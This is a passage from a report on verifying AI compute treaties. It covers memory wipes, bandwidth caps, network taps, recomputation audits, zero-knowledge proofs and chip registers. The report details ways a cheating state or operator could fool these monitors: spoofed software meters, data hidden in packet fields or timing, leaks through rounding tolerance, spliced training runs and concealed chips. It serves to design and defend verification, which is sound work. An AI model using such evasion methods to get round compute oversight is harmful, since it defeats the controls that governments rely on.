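The simplest improvement is to take the disks out, as one version of the retrofit already does. The 43-minute figure would then apply, and a daily wipe would use about 3% of a site's capacity. Removing the disks would also eliminate the hidden space in them. But data centres would need a different layout, which Amodo wants to study.

Amodo Design also plans to test wiping only part of a system each time, writing to several disks at once, and using the AI chips to calculate the values for the disks. Another approach is to stream random data into the rack from outside. A GB200 rack has about 500 terabytes of memory of all kinds, so this would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. A much faster connection that inspectors controlled could cut the time to minutes. Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

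### Loading models and handling video

A cap that blocks model updates also blocks the loading of approved models. At 125 kB/s, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. Even in the four-chip test, loading the model exceeded the 1 MB/s limit before the first request arrived.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. A two-way connection would let racks exchange full updates, so the safest design seems to be one that carries data only into the rack, only from the bank of approved models, and only right after a wipe.

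Images and video are harder to accommodate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that video generation stayed within their limit, because making a video takes so much computation that little data leaves the node. Image generation came closer to the limit. If it were scaled up from four chips to 72, its peak traffic would reach at least 12 MB/s, and newer chips would generate images faster.

Models that read images need even more bandwidth. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack handling many image requests sends 30–60 MB/s. Training a DeepSeek-R1-sized model at full speed with Covenant-72B's compression would require sending about 60 MB/s. A cap high enough for image-heavy customers would therefore barely slow that kind of training.

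Separate caps on incoming and outgoing traffic would help, because a rack that reads images and answers in text needs a lot of incoming data but very little outgoing. Scher and Thiergart would also make most racks text-only and put extra oversight on the few that handle images and video. That seems workable for a short pause, but it would be expensive if most customers came to rely on AI agents that watch a screen.

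Agents are also difficult to support because they often search the web or run code while they work. Under Lucid's design, both would have to happen outside the rack, and the results would come back as a new request. Lucid expects modest changes for ordinary text services but much more disruption for research and interactive debugging.

### Who runs the meter?

In the July experiment, the monitor was a program that ran on the same machines as the workload. The prover would install it, connect it to a dashboard and vouch for the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this version as "trivially spoofable" and say an average developer could mask violations with little effort. The monitor also covered only the connections they used in the tests, and a real data centre has others, such as management networks.

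Software meters would take an engineering team a couple of weeks to set up, need no new hardware and reveal nothing about what customers write. A company could adopt one voluntarily to build confidence in its own country, where a regulator can also question staff and punish false reports.

Between rival states, the limit would have to be enforced by a physical device that the inspecting country trusts. Amodo has built a prototype that limits each tray's traffic using a network card with its own processor. Lucid Computing suggests putting two limiters in a row, one from each country. Traffic would have to pass through both, so neither country could loosen the cap alone, though either could still cut the site off.

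Inspectors would also need to rule out other routes between racks. Scher and Thiergart note that a connection of about 500 megabits a second, similar to a 5G phone's, could be enough for a distributed training run. That is about six times the 10 MB/s cap. They suggest metal enclosures to block radio signals. The limit is also reversible, since a government that left the agreement could reconnect the fast network. This is convenient if the rules change legitimately, but it means the physical changes alone would not restrain a determined state for long.

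## Recording traffic and recomputing samples of it

A cap on a rack's traffic limits how much data leaves but doesn't show inspectors what the data is. If a rack is allowed 10 MB/s for customers' answers, its owner could use that bandwidth to send compressed training updates instead. Network taps and recomputation address this by making the owner account for what the traffic contains.

### From a customer's question to an audit

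The taps record traffic as hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the data. SHA-256, a common method, reduces any piece of data to 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the data from its hash or to find two records with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a commitment that lets inspectors detect whether the owner has replaced a record without letting them read it.

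*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows one customer's request through the whole process:

1. The request reaches a rack over a frontend cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable hashes everything that passes in groups of packets, the small parcels in which networks carry data. It doesn't interpret any of the contents.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier.
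3. The prover keeps the traffic in readable form, with a list showing which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching traffic into a sealed facility inside the data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
5. Computers in the facility hash the traffic again to confirm that it is genuine. They then run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded answer.
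6. The computers also check the work against the agreed rules, such as a list of approved models. If they all reach the same verdict, the facility releases it in a format that both sides fixed in advance. When nothing is wrong, the verdict could simply repeat the hashes that the verifier asked about.

A prover that can't produce traffic to match a hash fails the audit outright. A recomputed answer that doesn't match the recorded one is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a lie, a faulty chip or a mistake in the recorded details. The two governments would need a procedure for finding the cause, and nobody has written one yet.

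Keeping all this traffic is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If every token travels separately in about 200 bytes of formatting, the site sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Dropping the repetitive formatting would greatly reduce this volume, but even without that, enough hard drives to store it would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, compared with 0.2–1.5% for taps on the much faster links inside.

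Hashes of very short records could reveal the text. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, could guess passages of up to about seven tokens of ordinary text within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

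### Each side watches the other's equipment

According to the system overview, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. The tap design therefore lets each country rely on its own processors and monitor the other's.

The monitoring relies on optical splitters, in which fused glass fibres send a copy of a light signal down a second cable. A splitter contains no logic to tamper with, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends out a hash, the prover receives the same signal through a splitter, calculates the expected hash and checks whether the tap has added anything.

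A malicious tap could still hide a message in the exact timing of its signal or in some property of the light. To prevent this, the prover passes the signal through its own device, which converts the light to electricity and back and sends the hashes on at times the prover chooses. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that this device hasn't altered any hashes.

The prover can also hide data in the customer traffic. Packets have address and sequence fields that can take almost any value, and their order and timing can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues would add an "active warden", a device that overwrites the free fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random values could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them jointly. Each side's machine commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the warden combines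 them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

The sealed facility would contain at least three computers with different components and software, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and nothing would leave unless their outputs matched. The verifier could still rig its computer to produce a mismatch, and the resulting lack of output would convey one bit of information. The prover and verifier would therefore have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate before investigating.

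Modern AI chips are too complicated for anyone, including the country that supplies them, to vouch for completely. In the system overview, a small, simple computer gives the recorded input to a fast AI chip but holds back the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it to fake a match.

This is still a design. Active wardens and high-speed taps exist separately, in research and in stock exchanges, but both depend on a single trusted owner. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

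### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the verifier checks each computation with probability p, and the prover has falsified n of them. The chance that all n escape is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the verifier checks one computation in a thousand (p = 0.001), it has a 63% chance of catching a prover who falsifies 1,000 computations. The chance rises to 95% for 3,000 false computations and to above 99.99% for 10,000. As a rule of thumb, a prover should expect to be caught after roughly 1/p false computations.

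The formula also works when p is the share of records that are false and n is the number of checks. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks will find at least one with 95% probability. This holds whether the data centre handled a million requests or a trillion, so a handful of computers can audit a very large site.

In the system overview's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1% would be 17 million false answers. Whether that matters depends on what the prover could do with them. The compressed training update in the previous section was 27 gigabytes, and a typical 600-token answer holds 1.2 kilobytes at two bytes per token, so hiding one update would take more than 22 million false answers. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would have about a 98% chance of noticing that a single rack had sent a single update. A training run needs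 many such updates from many racks.

These odds apply only if a false record fails whenever the verifier checks it. Baker and colleagues describe how a prover could get around this by joining pieces of several training runs and presenting them as one continuous run. Each piece would pass on its own, and only the few steps where the pieces meet would fail, so random sampling would probably miss them. Inference is much less vulnerable to this, because each answer can be checked separately.

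### Why the same input can give different answers

Recomputation is complicated because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Rounding causes more trouble than the way chatbots pick among likely tokens partly at random, which is easy to handle because the prover can record the starting number (the seed) of the random sequence.

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions for each token. Tiny differences can occasionally change which token the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

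The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Batch size changes from moment to moment with customer demand. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted values by about one part in ten million at 32-bit precision and one in ten thousand at 16-bit. With one 8-bit method, the shifts reached 0.03.

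#### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier who can't reproduce an answer exactly has to accept answers that are close enough. The prover can then hide information by choosing among the acceptable answers.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this gap in 2025 for a model with 30 billion parameters. With checks set to raise one false alarm in 10,000, the hidden information was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

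The same leak is far less useful for training. A rack of 72 chips, each running at 2,000 tokens a second, could hide about 1.8 kilobytes a second, so one 27-gigabyte update would take almost six months to send. A verifier who only wants to prevent large training runs could therefore accept approximate matches. The tolerance is a serious problem if the verifier is worried about a stolen model, or about a short but valuable result such as the design of a better algorithm.

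#### Exact recomputation

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the verifier may not need a tolerance at all. Cankaya ran common inference software on rented Nvidia chips and got results that matched to the last bit whenever five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's parameters, in the numerical format actually used
- the way the model is divided among chips
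- the software versions
- the batch size

Two chips of the same type gave identical results, and the contents of the other requests in a batch made no difference. Only the batch size changes constantly during normal service, and recording it requires one extra number per step.

Cankaya found one source of real randomness, in code that lets parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. It affected only some models in compressed integer formats. One model with 8 billion parameters gave repeatable results with one piece of code but not with another, so the prover could usually avoid the problem by changing software.

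The verifier doesn't need the prover's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how Nvidia's chips round numbers. In one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, with an input of 4,000 tokens, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. It also matched the model's other main type of block on four kinds of Nvidia chip.

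Rounding errors can help reveal hidden work. If a prover secretly adds its own work to a batch, the batch size changes, and the customers' answers may no longer match the record to the last bit. This check can miss hidden work because some changes in batch size don't affect the results, especially for long inputs.

The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. The imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, but Cankaya sees no obstacle in principle to supporting them. Training is harder to recompute exactly because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and developers have their own reasons to use them, since they make training more stable and easier to debug.

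#### What deterministic software costs

A prover could avoid recording the batch size by using software whose results don't depend on it. Cankaya estimates that the version published in 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduces throughput by about 20%. A participant in an online discussion of Plan A gave the company's figure as 5%. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models. At the 72,000-chip site in the earlier example, a 5% loss would equal the work of 3,600 chips, and a 20% loss the work of 14,400.

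If software gives the same results at any batch size, inspectors can't use those results to detect that the prover lied about the batch size. A treaty might therefore require software whose results vary with batch size, which would also be cheaper.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips. In one test, an image model marking out part of a picture matched a conventional version at all 65,536 pixels compared. The paper compares the method's speed only with its own slow baseline, so the slowdown for a commercial service is unknown.

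Reproducing a model's answers exactly doesn't guarantee identical network traffic, because operating systems divide data into packets differently each time. The prover must therefore either store the traffic as sent or use special networking software. The frontend also carries staff logins, file transfers and error reports, which no model can regenerate. The system overview leaves open how much of this traffic a prover could explain through recomputation, which matters because someone could hide data in any traffic that nobody can check.

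### Who should control the recomputation server?

A server that the verifier trusts gives the strongest evidence, because inspectors know exactly which program it runs and it can examine the model, the code and the customer's request. It needs little computing power. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 requests of average length a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about three high-end server processors. Imitating another chip's rounding would take at least ten times as many. With much longer requests and ten times as many batches to check, the total would reach thousands of processors, which is still small compared with a site that has 100,000 AI chips.

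The drawback of this approach is that it puts secrets at risk. Suppose shielding and filters limit any hidden signal from the server to one kilobit a second. Stealing a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would then take about 250 years, but stealing a page of text would take less than half a minute. A customer's medical question or the central idea of a new training method fits on a page. This is why the system overview calls for several computers that must agree and for much stricter shielding around the facility than around the racks. It also proposes building the facility on the prover's own site, so that no readable data has to leave.

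The prover could instead run the server on hardware that it trusts. Inspectors would see only hashes, which they would compare with those from the taps, and they would control what enters the server and how long it runs. This would protect trade secrets and customers far better, but the verifier would no longer know what program is running, and both sides would have to trust the devices that hash the server's input and output.

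Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted server, because they let the verifier confirm mathematically that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data used in it.

| | Server trusted by the verifier | Server trusted by the prover | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier can confirm | The exact model, code and answer | That an isolated server reproduces the output from the input, within limits on size and time | That a committed model produced the answer |
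| What it exposes | Potentially everything it processes | Little beyond hashes, sizes and timing | Usually the model's architecture, and in some systems the prompt and answer |
| Computing cost | Small, because of sampling | Small, because of sampling | Very high for each proof |
| Main weakness | Leaks to a rival state | The program stays hidden | Cost, and errors in the proof software |

For a treaty in the next few years, the server trusted by the verifier looks the most practical of the three for text from approved models. But a company protecting an unreleased model from a rival government would have good reason to prefer either of the others.

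### Zero-knowledge proofs and the million-fold overhead

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the prover first commits to a model's parameters and then proves that this model produces a certain output from a certain input. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. The system overview cites zkLLM, a 2024 method that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one chip produces about 108 proofs a day.

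Even this is useful if only a sample of answers has to be proved. By setting aside 100 chips, the owner of the 200,000-chip fleet could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the answers were false. For a model a hundred times larger, the overview estimates that 1,000 chips would be needed, assuming that the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests. This may be optimistic, since average requests are about 6,000 tokens long, nearly three times the length tested.

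A self-described non-expert who reviewed Plan A's verification methods in 2026 measured a much higher cost. In tests with very small models, proving that one token came from a committed model took more than a million times as long as producing it. The reviewer nevertheless argued that this was bearable:

- The data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs.
- At a million-fold overhead, it can prove one token in a billion.
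- A prover could then send about a billion false tokens before it should expect to be caught, which is only a couple of gigabytes.

One Plan A author accepted the point about sampling and admitted they had assumed that every token would need a proof. But specialists had told them that each proof must also cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation. If there are 10,000 earlier tokens on average, the computation needed increases by a further factor of 10,000. The data centre could then prove only one token in ten trillion, and the prover could hide about 20 terabytes.

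The reviewer replied that the prover could avoid the overhead by publishing hashes of the model's working notes on the conversation and proving only the latest step. But the reviewer also noticed that the original estimate was wrong, because each step produces new working notes, about 30 kilobytes for one large model, and a false step could hide data there as well. A billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes.

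Both corrections give a hidden volume of about 30 terabytes, roughly ten thousand times the first estimate. At 27 gigabytes per compressed update, that is about one update from each of 1,000 racks. A large training run needs far more than one round of updates, so the basic argument still holds for training, but it fails for theft because 30 terabytes could hold thirty copies of a one-terabyte model.

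Rounding complicates proofs too, because proof systems work with whole numbers. In the reviewer's tests, proving a whole-number version of a model took about a tenth of the computation needed to prove the chip's exact arithmetic. But its answers differed slightly from the original's, which left room to hide about 0.3 bits per token. Errors in proof software are another risk, since a missing condition can let a false claim pass as proven without anyone noticing.

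Newer methods also sample inside the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the prover commit to a record of the model's intermediate steps and then open randomly chosen parts of it. A full proof takes minutes, and in a test on a model with 7 billion parameters this method avoided most of that time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends layer-by-layer proofs to models with 70 billion parameters. It warns that its proofs cover a standardised rerun of the model and are not evidence that the original computation took place. Taps could supply some of that evidence by recording the original answer, provided the rerun gives exactly the same tokens. The paper's system makes prompts and answers public, so it would need changes before it could protect customers' privacy.

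Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes the common view that such proofs are impractical at frontier scale. To be affordable, a proof system would probably have to add less than 10% to the cost of a training run.

### Was the program training or inference?

A matching output shows that the declared program produced the recorded traffic, but not what kind of program it was. A prover could honestly declare and accurately repeat a computation that is a training step.

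Plan A's list of approved models and inference code is enough if the verifier owns the server and the governments are willing to allow only known models. It doesn't help with a secret model or a company's own inference code. Inspectors could try to read unfamiliar code and decide what it does, but a prover might disguise it. A theorem in computer science also rules out any automatic method that classifies every possible program correctly. Inspectors would have to accept some false alarms or restrict how provers may write their programs.

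Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid reading the program in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They look at the size of each piece of work instead. The prover commits to a frozen copy of a model and its code. A workload is compartmentalised if the prover can divide its traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs, (x, y), that all satisfy three limits:

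- size of x ≤ A
- size of y ≤ B
- operations needed to compute y from x and the frozen copy ≤ C

Ordinary inference satisfies such limits easily. A customer's question and the model's answer are small, and computing the answer doesn't require anyone else's conversation. Even the million-token input mentioned earlier is only about 2 megabytes.

Training has to exceed at least one limit. Suppose A and B are 2 megabytes, and C is the work of running a trillion-parameter model over a million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, C is 2 × 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, is 500,000 times the limit for one piece of work. Its trillion tokens of training text would take up about 2 terabytes, a million times the limit on inputs.

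The prover might then divide the run into 500,000 small steps. But each step has to start with the model as the previous step left it, and that version isn't in the frozen copy, so the prover would have to supply it as part of the input. For a very large current model, the parameters and other training state come to 10–20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the limit. Clever compression could narrow this gap, but the gap is very large.

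The verifier needs to know only the sizes, the amount of computation and whether the hashes match. The check could therefore run on a server that the company trusts, and the company could keep its model, code and customers' data secret. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass, even with algorithms designed to defeat the check. Their argument is theoretical, and one of them describes the gap in orders of magnitude rather than as a measured slowdown.

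The limits also have to allow for legitimate uses. Video can exceed 2 megabytes in a few seconds, and an AI agent may work on one task for days, but raising the limits for such work would make cheating easier too. Light fine-tuning is another likely gap, because a small adjustment to a model may fit into a few megabytes. The verifier would have to limit how often the prover replaces the frozen copy, because each new copy could contain the results of the last round of training.

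The three limits would only partly cover reinforcement learning. They would allow a model to generate attempts, which a hidden site could then collect and use to update the model. Plan A's list of approved models would keep the updated model from being brought back to generate more attempts, but compartmentalisation alone wouldn't if the owner could commit to any model it wanted.

### Work that leaves no trace in the traffic

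Taps record only what crosses a cable. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the frontend directly stop only the export of a hidden computation's results, not the computation itself. A data centre could run undeclared experiments between customers' requests and try to send out a short conclusion.

One way to detect hidden work is to add up the declared work and check whether the chips had time for anything else. This is difficult with inference, which typically uses less than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity because the chip spends so much time reading from memory. Filling the unused capacity with pointless calculations would leave no room for hidden work, but it would waste electricity and could slow the service. Frequent memory wipes seem more practical because they destroy hidden results before they can build up.

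The results could also leak through untapped channels, such as radio signals or small variations in the power supply. The system overview proposes filters and jammers to keep these channels below a few kilobits a second, because blocking them completely is unrealistic. At one kilobit a second, a 27-gigabyte update would take almost seven years to send, but a few lines describing a better algorithm would take only seconds.

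## Declaring chips between the United States and China, and finding undeclared ones

Taps, traffic caps and memory wipes only work in data centres that inspectors know about. Before two rival states can rely on these measures, each needs a credible list of the other's chips.

In August 2026 an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, examined an agreement built on such lists. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. These runs would be legal only if the state declared them and allowed monitoring. Neither country would have to slow down, but each would get warning of what the other was training. The article describes this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still useful because surprises would do less harm.

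### What a declaration might contain

National law in both countries would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and request access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

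Suppose they set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A declaration for one data centre might then state:

- **Inventory:** 40,000 H100s, with their serial numbers
- **Site:** the building's address and power supply
- **Owner:** a cloud company, which rents the chips to an AI developer
- **Use:** one training run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 of the chips for 100 days, with the other 11,000 serving customers

Any of these entries could be false. If the other 11,000 chips were secretly added to the run, it would be more than a third larger than declared. Checks on the site could catch that, but not a second data centre that the state had left off the list, so the search for missing entries starts with the chips.

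### From the factory to the building

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from production onwards instead of looking for suspicious data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Going by the earlier figure for 20,000 H100s, each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts plus cooling. In 2023 the world had around 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and many of them could house such a cluster without looking unusual.

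In a chip register, the chips that a country has made or imported, minus those it has exported or destroyed, should equal the chips at its declared sites. Suppose factory and customs records show deliveries of a million chips, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 30,000. If the declared sites hold 955,000, then 15,000 are missing. The other government would then know that there are chips to look for, but not where they are. At 40% utilisation, 15,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months.

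Production records should be fairly easy to get, because few companies design and make advanced chips. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, both governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. To trace chips already sold, the auditors would check the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

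Older chips are the hardest to declare. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen cited journalists' interviews with eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, and their owners would be admitting how they got them. Without an amnesty, those owners would have a strong reason not to register their chips, so the agreement would probably need one.

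Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. A participant in the online debate about the AI Futures Project's plan thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a secret project with no new supply would gradually lose its chips, but an owner could also falsely report thousands of failures unless inspectors certified the chips' destruction, as MIRI's draft treaty would require.

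#### Checking where a chip is

MIRI describes a way to check remotely whether a chip is still at its registered location. Servers in several places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. The combined timings can therefore narrow down the chip's location.

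The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. A well-equipped attacker could extract the key and put it in another device, which would answer from the declared address while the real chip was used elsewhere. MIRI notes that current chips aren't built to withstand this. Inspectors would get better evidence by visiting in person to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and they could start almost immediately if both governments let them in.

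### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the main sources of evidence into six layers, three that use technology and three that depend on people. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so an agreement could survive the failure of one or two.

| Layer | Example of what it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | A chip ran something other than the declared work | Some features are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
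| Network taps | The traffic doesn't match the declared work | Pilots on a few racks |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | The chips did more work than declared | Needs suitable sensors and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff know of a false entry or a secret site | Could start now |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts of a project | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Messages, purchases or construction point to a secret site | Already in use |

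#### The technical layers

On-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they record the computation where it happens. Their main drawback is that a rival has to trust the chip's supplier.

Power meters are simpler. The 29,000 chips in the example would draw at least 36 megawatts while training, so a reading that high would be strong evidence against a declaration that they were idle. False declarations about the kind of work are much harder to detect this way, because busy chips use a lot of power whether they are training models or serving customers. Baker and colleagues say that more research is needed on predicting how much power a declared job should use.

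#### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret project needs builders, engineers and managers, and any of them might talk. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 18% with 20 people, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500.

Those figures are too optimistic for a determined state, because it would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families. The number of people involved may also shrink as AI systems take over research and administration. For similar reasons, Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, although the programmes are simple, have precedents and need no new equipment.

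Interviews have a similar weakness, because they fail if staff can lie convincingly. Better lie detection might help, and the AI Futures Project's scenario relies on it to rule out secret projects by 2040. But Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology.

#### Intelligence, satellites and power companies

Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites without permission by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Satellite images can supplement this work, though Baker and colleagues consider them less robust. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts detection methods partly by the access they require. A state can use some on its own, while others require flights over the territory or cooperation from power companies.

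According to the same paper, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but its existence could not be ruled out with full confidence if a state were actively hiding it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models in underwater data centers and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

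An agreement signed today would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. More than a year later, tests of that hardware still cover only a few racks.

### How much could stay hidden

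Published estimates of hidden compute vary widely. The AI Futures Project estimates 1.5%, with an 80% confidence interval that goes as low as 0.1%. Keeping hidden compute to 0.1% would take very good records and a lot of cooperation.

*How to Catch a GPU* gives a higher figure. It says that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million can probably be traced too, leaving roughly a million, or 5%, untraced. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since someone would have to be very lucky to gather all the untraced chips in one place. However, tracing a chip to its owner doesn't establish which building it is in, so the locations of the other 95% would still need checking.

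These shares limit what any check on declared sites can achieve. Let h be the hidden share of the world's compute, and suppose that traffic caps and other measures make banned training s times slower at every declared site. The training capacity available to cheats, as a share of all compute, is then:

h + (1 − h) ÷ s

The table applies this to the three estimates and a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents. The third column assumes one party controls all the hidden chips and can run them together at 40% utilisation.

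| Hidden share | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Capacity left if declared sites are 10 times slower | 100 times slower | 1,000 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 193 days | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5% | 225,000 | 13 days | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 750,000 | 4 days | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |

Better taps and better chip records make each other more valuable. If 5% of compute is hidden, spending heavily to get from a hundredfold slowdown to a thousandfold one achieves little, but if only 0.1% is hidden, the same improvement would cut the remaining capacity by more than four-fifths.

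The agreement in the War on the Rocks article wouldn't slow declared sites, so its main problem is the choice of threshold. In a year, 225,000 hidden H100s could perform almost 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 15,000 could perform nearly 2 × 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, neither government could be sure that the other had declared every run above it. They could be much more confident about runs that need millions of chips.

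#### Would a hidden project matter?

A hidden project would still have far less compute than the rest of the world. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has around 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with 1.5% of existing compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

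That calculation depends on how many good ideas reach the project from outside, which is one reason Plan A favours bigger training runs over better algorithms. If someone published a much more efficient algorithm, the decade could shrink a lot.

The project would also have to stay secret throughout. One participant in the debate put the chance that espionage would uncover it at over 70%, but in a scenario where governments had already dismantled the chip industry. The agreement might end first. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

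### More assurance exposes more secrets

The War on the Rocks article takes its main lesson from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but also opportunities for spying.

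Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and they failed to agree on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that would have needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover enormous training runs at known sites and leave out everything smaller.

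The article draws on work by three political scientists. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos stay in one place, look distinctive and are visible from above, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a building full of legitimate trade secrets.

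AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. A monitor who checks a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. An accurate declaration also gives the other country a list of targets. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* deliberately accepts this vulnerability and calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction".

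AI systems can help inspectors detect a banned training run, but they can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of compute totals might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images, job adverts and power data, it might show when the next model is due. Governments would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from records their rival had kept.

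If they respond by reporting less, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more intrusive checks. A War on the Rocks article describes this as the central difficulty, because progress on one part of verification can make another part worse.

The article's answer is "filterability". The inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and the evidence of compliance should be technically separate from everything else. Some of the methods in the previous section, such as compartmentalisation, serve this purpose and can improve the trade-off between assurance and secrecy. But the article calls it "conjecture" whether they would work against a state.

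### Could inspectors move in now?

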